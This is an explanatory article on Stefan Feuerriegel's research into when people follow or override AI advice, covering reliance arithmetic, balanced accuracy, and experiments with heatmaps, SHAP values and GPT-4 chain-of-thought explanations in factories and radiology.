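# Stefan Feuerriegel's research on human-AI decision-making and explainable AI

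## Following and overriding AI advice: the question and its terms

Stefan Feuerriegel is a professor at LMU Munich, where he heads the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Management and belongs to the School of Management and the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Statistics. According to LMU Munich, he received his doctorate from the University of Freiburg in 2015 and was an assistant professor at ETH Zurich before his current post. Research on how people use AI advice is a small part of his published work. The bibliography page *Stefan Feuerriegel* lists at least 202 papers from 2012 to 2025. Far more of them are about causal machine learning (estimating from data what a treatment or policy would change) or about rumours, hate speech and propaganda on social media than about explanations.

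A person who works with an AI system often gets only an answer, such as a quality score for a circuit board or a probability that a chest X-ray shows a lesion. The system is usually right but sometimes wrong, so the person has to decide each time whether to follow it. A black-box AI gives its output without showing how it was produced, so people can only weigh the score against their own reading of the board or the X-ray. Explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a model gave a particular output, gives them something more to check. The question is whether this helps them judge a particular piece of advice.

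*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which Feuerriegel co-wrote, predicted that experts who see an explanation would follow right advice more often and overrule wrong advice more often. The explanation doesn't change the model's score or make it more accurate, but experts can check the explanation against what they know. If the system points to a component that a worker can see is sound, the worker has a reason to overrule it that the score alone would not give.

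Explanations could also have the opposite effect, because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) counted 53 studies that prominently featured explainability or the communication of uncertainty, with effects in both directions. To settle the question, an experiment has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals the advice and the explanation in stages within the same decision. Senoner and colleagues instead randomly assigned people to receive either the score alone or the same score with an explanation.

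### Models that people can read, and models that need explaining

Some models need no separate explanation. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. If a model predicts delivery time as two days plus one day for every 500 kilometres, a reader can see why it gives four days for a parcel that travels 1,000 kilometres. A reader who knows that a bridge on the route is closed can also see that the model doesn't account for the closure. A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions, and a reader can follow the path from the first question to the answer. Senoner and colleagues note that readability comes in degrees. Generalised additive models, which let each input act through its own curve instead of a straight line, are still readable, but less directly.

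Nobody can read a deep neural network with millions of parameters in this way. For such models, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near a single case and shows people the simple model. Another, SHAP, credits each input with a share of the prediction, called its SHAP value, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

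For images, explanations are commonly heatmaps, overlays that mark the regions that mattered most for the model's output. An early technique called occlusion covers each patch of the image in turn with a grey square, reruns the model and measures how much the output changes. The heatmap then highlights the patches that changed the output most. Many later techniques instead calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or to features inside the network.

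LIME, SHAP values and heatmaps can all explain a single case. Other post-hoc methods describe a model as a whole, for instance by ranking its inputs by importance across all cases. Such a ranking may help an engineer, but a radiologist reading an X-ray needs an explanation of the model's prediction for that X-ray. All post-hoc explanations are separate from the model, so they can misrepresent it. For example, a simple model fitted around one prediction can misstate what the complicated model did. A regression avoids this problem because its coefficients are the model itself.

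### What people do with advice

Adherence means giving the same answer as the AI, and overriding means giving a different one. Whether either is good or bad depends on whether the AI was right. Following wrong AI advice is over-reliance, and the tendency to do so is also called automation bias. People can also err by rejecting correct advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the algorithm is more accurate. Appropriate reliance is following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

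In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon and reported five studies in which people could bet on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, bet on it less, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse among laypeople, who gave more weight to identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. This finding is relevant to studies of radiologists, who are also experts.

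Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that one person may trust a system highly only because it tends to agree with them, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. A hospital therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to find out whether its doctors catch the system's errors. Counting how often they agree with the system doesn't work either, because the count rises whether the answer they accept is right or wrong.

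Senoner and colleagues therefore measure task performance, meaning how well people do the job itself, because that is what businesses and healthcare organisations mainly care about. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how loosely performance is related to adherence, using an example that comes down to three cases. The AI is right on two of them, and a person follows it on two and overrides it on one. If the person overrides the AI's one mistake, all three final answers are right. If the person overrides one of the AI's right answers, only one final answer is right. Performance is 100% or 33%, even though the AI's accuracy and the person's adherence are the same both times.

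People may also agree with an AI without having been influenced by it. A worker who would have rejected a circuit board anyway still counts as adhering to an AI that flags the board. For this reason, people in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis gave an answer before they saw the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. But when the first answer matches the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers cannot infer anything about reliance.

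Senoner and colleagues showed the advice together with the image and recorded a single answer, so their figures for following and overruling the advice measure agreement and disagreement with it. Comparing two randomly assigned groups can still show whether explanations improve the results, but not whether a given worker changed their mind about a given board. Senoner and colleagues' design is stronger than most in its choice of participants, because they recruited people who do such work for a living, while 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used laypeople or crowd workers.

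### What following and overriding are worth

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that the person will override the system's wrong recommendations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) that people often cannot tell whether a recommendation is correct, so they follow wrong advice or override right advice. For tasks with two possible answers, such as faultless or defective, simple arithmetic shows how much each error lowers decision quality.

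Let the AI be right with probability p. People follow its right advice at rate a and override its wrong advice at rate r. They can arrive at the right answer by two routes. Either the AI was right and they followed it, which happens with probability p·a, or the AI was wrong and they overrode it, which happens with probability (1 − p)·r. Adding the two gives

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The restriction to two answers matters for the second term because overriding wrong advice then always gives the right answer. Someone who overrides a wrong "faultless" has answered "defective", which is correct, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still choose another wrong one.

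Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time (p = 0.90) and that people override half of its wrong advice (r = 0.50). If they follow 95% of its right advice (a = 0.95), team accuracy is 0.855 + 0.05, or 90.5%. If they follow only 90% of it, accuracy falls to 0.81 + 0.05, or 86%. To make up those 4.5 points by catching more errors, people would have to override 95% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, so a one-point change in a affects accuracy nine times as much as a one-point change in r. Rejecting good advice can therefore lower accuracy more than missing errors does.

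| How people treat an AI that is right 90% of the time | a | r | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Reject little good advice, catch half the errors | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Reject more good advice, catch half the errors | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Reject more good advice, catch nearly all errors | 90% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Override one answer in ten at random | 90% | 10% | 82% |

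A person who accepts everything scores exactly p, the same as the AI alone. The team does better than that only if

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

which is to say, if people repair more of the AI's errors than they spoil of its right answers. With a = 0.95 they spoil 4.5 answers in every hundred, and need to catch more than 45% of the errors to come out ahead. With a = 0.90 they spoil nine in every hundred, while the AI makes only ten errors, so they need to catch more than 90%. Once a falls below about 89%, even a perfect eye for errors will not do. The better the AI, the less room there is: if it is right 99% of the time, a team that rejects 2% of its right advice will lose to it even after catching every single error.

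General suspicion does not help, as the last row of the table shows. An explanation that made people warier of all advice would raise r and lower a, and with a good AI the loss would usually outweigh the gain. To help, an explanation has to make people treat right and wrong advice differently. The formula does not show which values of a and r are achievable. If the X-rays that the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, r may stay low however carefully they look.

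*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that in most empirical studies the AI alone performs much better than the person and the AI together. In the paper's own experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little, and explanations made no clear difference. Studies in medicine can report much better results, but they often compare people working with AI against people working without it. Of 87 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that made this comparison, 76 reported positive outcomes. By this measure, a doctor who goes from 75% to 85% with the help of an AI that scores 90% is a success, even though the AI alone would have scored higher.

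### Balanced accuracy

So far "accuracy" has meant the share of all cases that someone gets right. That figure misleads when one of the two answers is rare. In the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 172 of the 200 circuit boards were faultless and 28 were defective, so a worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time without finding one defect. They used balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases judged correctly:

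balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP/P + TN/N)

P and N are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and TP and TN are the numbers of each that the person judged correctly. In the factory experiment, the faultless boards are the positives, though swapping the labels would not change the average. The worker who approves everything scores 100% on the faultless boards and 0% on the defective ones, for an average of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

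Whether an AI alone or a team working with it performs better can depend on the measure. In a hypothetical batch of 100 boards, 90 are faultless and ten are defective. The AI alone approves all the faultless boards but finds only five of the defects, so it judges 95 boards correctly. The team finds nine defects but rejects nine good boards, so it judges 90 correctly.

| | Faultless boards approved (of 90) | Defective boards rejected (of 10) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
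|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Team | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

The AI scores five points higher than the team on plain accuracy, but the team scores fifteen points higher on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives one defective board the weight of nine good ones because good boards are nine times as common in the test images, so finding four more defects outweighs throwing away nine good boards. Whether a factory would agree depends on what a missed defect costs it, which the measure doesn't include. Senoner and colleagues argue that a missed defect or lung lesion does more harm than a false alarm, so they report the detection rate separately.

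Balanced accuracy also changes what the team formula implies, because it averages the formula's results for the faultless and the defective boards. The AI is right on only five of the ten defective boards in the example, so p is 0.50 there, and catching its errors counts as much as following its correct advice. The team follows all the correct advice on these boards and overrides four of the five wrong answers, so its accuracy on them is 0.50 + 0.40, or 90%. On the faultless boards the AI makes no errors, so overriding it can only lower the team's accuracy. A team that looks too distrustful by plain accuracy may therefore be overriding the AI on the right boards, if the AI's mistakes are mostly missed defects and the overrides catch them.

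## Explanations that show which inputs mattered: experiments in factories and radiology

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used SHAP values to find out why some transistor chips fail. They worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, a maker of high-power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Its chips go through 200 production processes before a final electrical test, and the share that pass is the yield. The team had records of 1,197 production batches, each with 3,614 measurements such as gas pressure, layer thickness and the number of scratches. Only one measurement had a correlation with yield above 0.25. The others either did not matter or mattered in combination. For example, a machine might lower the yield only if the batch also passes through a certain machine in another process.

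To capture such combinations, the team trained a model made of many decision trees to predict a batch's yield. They then used SHAP values to split each prediction among the measurements:

predicted yield = average prediction + sum of the SHAP values of all measurements

Suppose the average prediction is 82 and the model predicts 70 for one batch. The batch's pressure might have a SHAP value of −9, its layer thickness −5 and its scratch count +2, which add up to the 12-point drop. To calculate these values, the method starts from the average prediction, gives the model the batch's measurements one at a time, and assigns each measurement the change in the prediction that follows. These changes can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. If either of two measurements alone changes nothing, but both together lower the prediction by ten points, the method assigns the whole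 drop to whichever comes second, so each averages −5 over the two orders.

A SHAP value describes one measurement in one batch. To rank processes, the team averaged the absolute size of each measurement's SHAP values across batches, then added these averages within each process. Using absolute sizes keeps harmful and helpful effects from cancelling out. Of the 200 processes, 159 scored below 0.1, while one that implants impurities in the silicon scored 4.18 and one that etches material away scored 2.30. Several machines could carry out each of these two processes, and in each, one machine had more favourable SHAP values than the others.

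SHAP values explain a model's predictions, which may not reflect physical causes, so the company tested the recommendation on 24 new silicon wafers in four groups of six. On a scale from the worst past batch (0) to the best (100), wafers that went through poorly rated machines in both processes had a yield of 38.2. Switching only the implantation machine raised the yield to 50.6, switching only the etching machine raised it to 85.7, and switching both raised it to 86.0. With both changes, yield loss was 21.7% lower than the historical average. The company later applied the method to a different chip, and yield loss fell by 51.3%, though this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

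The experiment varied the machines, and no group of engineers worked without explanations. The study therefore shows that the changes worked, but it does not isolate the effect of the explanations on human judgment.

### The same score with and without a heatmap

In two experiments published in 2024, Senoner and colleagues randomly chose which participants saw a heatmap alongside the score.

One experiment took place in a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, about ten seconds per image. Beside each image they saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The AI had learned only from images of faultless boards, and its score measured how closely a new image resembled them. Some workers also saw a heatmap that coloured each part of the board by how much it deviated.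 Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. The team analysed the answers of 48 workers, 22 without the heatmap and 26 with it.

In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States judged online whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. For each X-ray, 61 of the radiologists saw a score from a neural network trained on 224,316 X-rays, and the other 52 saw the score and a heatmap.

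The table gives the averages for each group. The detection rate is the share of defective boards, or of X-rays with lesions, that people identified. The plain accuracies for people were calculated from the published rates.

| | Boards: score only | Boards: score and heatmap | Boards: AI alone | X-rays: score only | X-rays: score and heatmap | X-rays: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
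| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong advice overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | – | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Plain accuracy (calculated) | 93.3% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% | 90.0% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – | 10.7 s | 10.3 s | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points in radiology. Senoner and colleagues report wide 95% confidence intervals of 3.3 to 12.0 points for the factory and 1.1 to 8.3 points for radiology. Heatmaps did not significantly affect speed in either experiment. Among the factory workers with heatmaps, 73.1% achieved a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

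The factory workers with heatmaps also found about three more of the 28 defects. The radiologists with heatmaps found no more lesions than those without, although the team had predicted they would, but they raised fewer false alarms about healthy patients. The team's explanation is that radiologists in both groups were cautious and leaned towards reporting a lesion.

### Where the gains came from

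The factory results fit the team's prediction that people with heatmaps would follow more of the correct advice and override more of the wrong advice. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct advice, but they overrode 50.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 57.7% for radiologists without heatmaps.

In each experiment the AI raised three false alarms and missed two defects or lesions, so it erred on five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Multiplying the numbers of right and wrong AI judgments by the rates in the table shows that, with a heatmap, the average factory worker followed right advice on about ten more boards and overrode wrong advice on half a board more. The average radiologist followed right advice on 4.4 more X-rays and overrode wrong advice on 0.3 fewer. Counted in images, nearly all of the improvement in both experiments came from people rejecting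 correct advice less often.

In the factory, workers missed defects by rejecting correct advice from the AI. The AI flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards, but workers who saw only its score found 23 on average, so they must have approved, on average, at least three boards that the AI had correctly flagged. This is probably because a low score does not show where the defect is. A worker with ten seconds to search a crowded circuit board may find nothing and conclude that the AI is wrong. With a heatmap, the worker can look straight at the suspicious component.

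Heatmaps also helped people who knew little about circuit boards. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with 430 people recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site, this time including a group without any AI. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the AI's score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. Detection rates were 53.6%, 66.4% and 77.7%. The heatmap improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points among factory workers. People who saw it followed 95.2% of the AI's correct advice, compared with 92.9% for those who saw the score alone, and overrode 79.1% of its wrong advice, compared with 65.8%. Their balanced accuracy was still well below the AI's own 95.6%.

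This replication shows that people can benefit without years of experience, at least when they have a faultless board to compare with. How the heatmap helped remains unclear. It may have helped people check the AI's reasons, as the team theorizes, or it may only have shown them where to look. To tell which, an experiment would need another group that sees a marker on the suspicious spot but gets no explanation of the model.

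The questionnaire answers do not suggest that heatmaps worked by making people trust the AI more. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they could trust it, factory workers averaged 4.9 without heatmaps and 5.0 with them, while radiologists averaged 3.9 without and 4.1 with them. Yet radiologists with heatmaps followed correct advice almost ten percentage points more often than those without.

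*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (2025) instead attributes the benefit of explanations to self-monitoring, in which an explanation prompts people to check their own thinking. Explanations reduced lay readers' errors both when the AI's recommendation was right and when it was wrong. The radiologists in the 2024 experiment improved only when the AI was right.

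### Did the radiologists improve on the AI?

Whether the radiologists working with the AI did better than the AI alone depends on the measure. The AI alone was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, or 90%. Putting the published rates into the team-accuracy formula gives about 71% (0.9 × 72.4% + 0.1 × 57.7%) for radiologists who saw only the AI's score and about 79% for those who also saw heatmaps. By plain accuracy, both groups would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

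The group with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, at 83.8% against 82.2%. The AI missed two of the seven lesions, whereas the radiologists missed fewer than one on average, and balanced accuracy gives each lesion the weight of about six healthy X-rays. But radiologists with heatmaps raised false alarms on about ten of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about fourteen for those without heatmaps and three for the AI. The group with heatmaps therefore raised about five more false alarms than the AI for each additional lesion it found. Many hospitals might accept that trade-off if a false alarm leads only to an extra scan.

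The number of extra false alarms for each additional lesion or defect found would be different in ordinary practice. Lesions or defects appeared in 14% of the images in both experiments, which the team acknowledges is more than these experts normally see. They cite an estimate that lung nodules appear on roughly one in 500 chest X-rays. If error rates stayed the same at that frequency, the radiologists with heatmaps would raise about 400 more false alarms than the AI for each additional nodule they found. The radiologists' error rates would probably change, because people who expect few lesions report fewer. Senoner and colleagues argue that the high share of lesions hardly affects their findings, because both groups saw the same images. That is a good reason to trust the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't justify a comparison with the AI alone.

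In the factory, workers with heatmaps also beat the AI on plain accuracy, by 98.6% to 97.5%, because they caught nearly all of its five errors and rejected fewer than three of its 195 right answers. Workers with the score alone caught most of the errors too, but they rejected about thirteen right answers, so they introduced far more mistakes than they corrected.

### How far the results carry

All the figures on overriding wrong advice come from five images per experiment. The judgments of 48 workers give a good estimate of how workers treat those five boards, but a weaker one of how they would treat other errors. The results might have differed if the AI had missed subtler defects or highlighted the wrong part of a board more convincingly.

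The team also points out that they tested only one kind of task, visual inspection, and one kind of explanation. Heatmaps suit this task unusually well because they can show an expert where to look for a defect or lesion. A SHAP value is harder to check. A loan officer who learns that an applicant's age lowered a credit score by four points cannot verify that number by looking at the applicant. A radiology experiment in 2026 tested a third kind of explanation, text written by language models. The AI systems of 2021 and 2024, by contrast, did one narrow job and returned a number.

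The team also made heatmaps of the X-rays with two other methods, which correlated with the original heatmaps at 0.92 and 0.63 on average. The radiologists never saw these alternatives, so the comparison doesn't measure how they would affect people.

Evidence from a wider range of tasks is much less favourable. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 publications, none of which was the 2024 paper. Haag measured effects as standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no support, but by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

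Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Explanations improved performance by 0.28 in high-risk studies but by only 0.05 in low-risk ones, and the 0.05 was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The effects in the 2024 experiments were much larger. The standardised difference, calculated from the published standard errors, was about 1.0 for the factory workers, 0.5 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the crowdworkers. The comparison with Haag is rough because these figures use balanced accuracy and Haag used the share of right answers, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of this size.

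Weak methods don't seem to account for it either. Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. The factory experiment excluded eight of its 56 participants, and Haag considers excluding more than 10% a warning sign. Five of the six workers who ran out of time were in the group without heatmaps. With all 56 included, however, the gain was 8.1 points instead of 7.7. The radiology result is somewhat more fragile. The gain stayed between 4.0 and 5.3 points under every combination of exclusion rules, but it was not statistically significant under one combination.

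The task better explains why the results differ. Haag argues that explanations help when they present information in a form that suits the decision. In the pooled studies, highlighted image regions helped festival visitors judge whether mushrooms were edible, while decision rules did not help people predict incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. But when people classified images of objects and dog breeds, explanations did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

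The average effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for methods that show which inputs mattered, including heatmaps, 0.07 for showing similar examples, and −0.02 for showing what would have changed the answer. A company that wants to know whether heatmaps will help its inspectors would therefore have to test them on its own images and compare the results with showing the score alone.

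## Written explanations from language models: the radiology experiment of 2026

A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but not why a mass there suggests one disease rather than another. A language model can write out such reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations make diagnoses more accurate. Feuerriegel is the corresponding author and one of three who supervised the work.

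The team recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type in their own diagnosis, as they would in practice.

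A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can process images as well as text. The team randomly assigned them to one of three formats:

- a short answer, giving one diagnosis with a brief rationale at most (24 radiologists)
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- a chain-of-thought explanation, giving one diagnosis with a step-by-step written rationale (23 radiologists)

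The team left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

### One patient, three kinds of advice

One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the middle layer of the eye.

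GPT-4's short answer was metastatic cancer that had probably started in the right eye, possibly as a melanoma. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, a non-cancerous inflammation, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but did not include melanoma of the eye. The chain-of-thought explanation gave six reasons for diagnosing metastatic melanoma of the eye, including that the long-standing blindness pointed to an old disease of the eye and that the masses in the liver suggested it had spread.

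A radiologist can check each of these reasons against the scans and the description. GPT-4's diagnosis was right, but one of its reasons was wrong. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it cited the removal of the eye, even though the description gives no result from the tissue.

The short answer for this patient also contained some reasoning. Short answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for chain-of-thought explanations and 209 for ranked lists. The experiment therefore compares long rationales with short ones more than it compares explanations with no explanation.

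### The gain in accuracy

Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations diagnosed the most patients correctly. The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought vs no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain-of-thought vs short answer | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Chain-of-thought vs ranked list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |
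| Short answer vs no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list vs no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, so a gain of 12.2 percentage points means about two and a half more correct diagnoses per radiologist. The advantage over the short answer is about one and a half diagnoses, and its interval barely excludes zero. Radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so a hospital could not have identified the best one by asking them.

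Groups of 23 to 30 people can differ in skill by chance. When the team adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar traits, chain-of-thought's lead over working without AI rose to 15.1 points. The paper also reports adjusted leads of 7.0 points over the short answer and 3.9 over the list, neither significant at the 5% level. These two figures may be mislabelled, because the paper also gives the 7.0, with the same interval, as a difference from the control group. If both are really the gains of the short answer and the list over working without AI, chain-of-thought led them by 8.1 and 11.2 points.

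Dropouts are another weakness. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and the team excluded 13 more. If radiologists dropped out for different reasons in different groups, the remaining groups may not be comparable. The paper also dates the experiment to November and December 2025, which cannot be right, because *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same sample size and results in March of that year.

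### Did the radiologists catch more errors?

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether GPT-4 was right. They measured how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, depending on whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct.

| Adherence to GPT-4's diagnosis | Short answer | Ranked list (first entry) | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
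| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Chain-of-thought explanations were associated with far less over-reliance than the ranked list. Radiologists followed the list's wrong first entry in 63 to 80% of cases, but a wrong chain-of-thought diagnosis in only about 30%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diseases. That would make a misdiagnosis more likely for the woman with the eye tumour, since all five entries were wrong. But it cannot fully explain the over-reliance, because the right diagnosis was second on the list for three of the seven patients for whom GPT-4's first entry was wrong.

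Chain-of-thought explanations had no such advantage over short answers. Radiologists followed wrong short answers in 25 to 31% of cases, about as often as wrong chain-of-thought diagnoses. LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the experiment, nevertheless warns that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence". The data support this for lists but not for short answers. In the same release, Feuerriegel says that a good AI answer is "not just correct, but verifiable" and recommends asking AI systems for their reasoning as well as an answer.

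The chain-of-thought's lead over the short answer came mainly from patients whom GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. GPT-4's short answers were right for 15 patients, and the average radiologist gave the same diagnosis for at most 13.5 of them (15 × 90.1%). Its chain-of-thought diagnoses were right for 16, and the average radiologist matched at least 14.5 of them (16 × 90.8%). The difference is at least one patient per radiologist, or five of the 7.2 points. Heatmaps had a similar effect in the 2024 experiments, where most of the improvement came from people rejecting correct advice less often.

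Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it did not. The errors did not make them more sceptical, which suggests that they were not judging the diagnosis by checking the reasoning. A long rationale may have reassured them about diagnoses they already found plausible.

The figures for wrong advice come from very few patients: four with chain-of-thought, five with the short answer and seven with the list. These were not all the same patients, so some formats may have produced errors that were easier to spot.

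### Better explanations or better diagnoses?

The three prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. Its accuracy was 80% with chain-of-thought, 75% with the short answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list, so radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations also received better advice. Chain-of-thought got one more diagnosis out of 20 right than the short answer did. Following that diagnosis could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to five percentage points, a large part of chain-of-thought's 7.2-point lead over the short answer.

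The team tried to separate the two effects with a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. With chain-of-thought, the odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were still about 1.7 times as high as with the short answer and 2.8 times as high as with the list. Multiplying the odds by 1.7 would raise a radiologist's accuracy from 70% to about 80%. But the regression cannot remove differences between the patients. If GPT-4 failed on a hard case with one prompt and an easy case with another, the regression counts both errors the same, regardless of difficulty.

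The advantage disappeared when the team compared the groups only on patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 94.0% with chain-of-thought, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. The percentages and group sizes suggest that only about eight patients remained. GPT-4 was probably right about all of them, since the groups often followed its errors and would otherwise have scored much lower. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about catching errors, but it gives no sign that a long rationale helps more than a list when both lead to the right diagnosis.

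GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists who saw its chain-of-thought explanations would have done better, on average, by copying its diagnosis every time. Some of its success could come from published quiz answers in its training data. To check, the team gave it the beginnings of the case descriptions and asked it to continue them. Its versions barely resembled the originals, which suggests that it had not memorised the descriptions, but it could still have learned some of the answers.

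GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is now old. Spitzer and colleagues think ranked lists might become more useful with more accurate models. Their experiment cannot show whether radiologists would still resist errors from a model that writes more convincingly.

### Experiments in which explanations misled people

A cleaner test keeps the recommendation the same and adds or removes only the explanation. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 cases and chose among five drugs by dividing 100 percentage points among them. The students then saw GPT-4o's advice, with or without its reasoning, and could change their answer. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases.

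Accuracy means the share of points that a student gave to the right drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when GPT-4o was wrong. Weighted by how often each happened, the net effect was a gain of 3.3 percentage points. The harm fell mostly on students who were right before they saw GPT-4o's wrong advice. Their accuracy after the advice was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

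Khanna and colleagues describe the effect as a multiplier. An explanation multiplies the weight that a reader gives to the recommended option by

exp(λ·q)

where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to that. A student with no opinion who knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should give its recommendation 73 points. If the explanation doubles the weight, the student gives it 84 points. The model assumes that q is on average the same for right and wrong advice, so explanations push people towards both equally. The explanation that Spitzer and colleagues give for their results requires the opposite, namely that wrong diagnoses come with reasoning that radiologists find less convincing.

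The format of the advice also affected the students. Some saw a single recommendation, like the radiologists given the short answer or chain-of-thought. When that recommendation was wrong, explanations lowered their performance by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other, and explanations of wrong advice lowered their performance by 6.6 points. As in the radiology experiment, people coped worse with errors when the AI offered several options, although Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to make students more careful.

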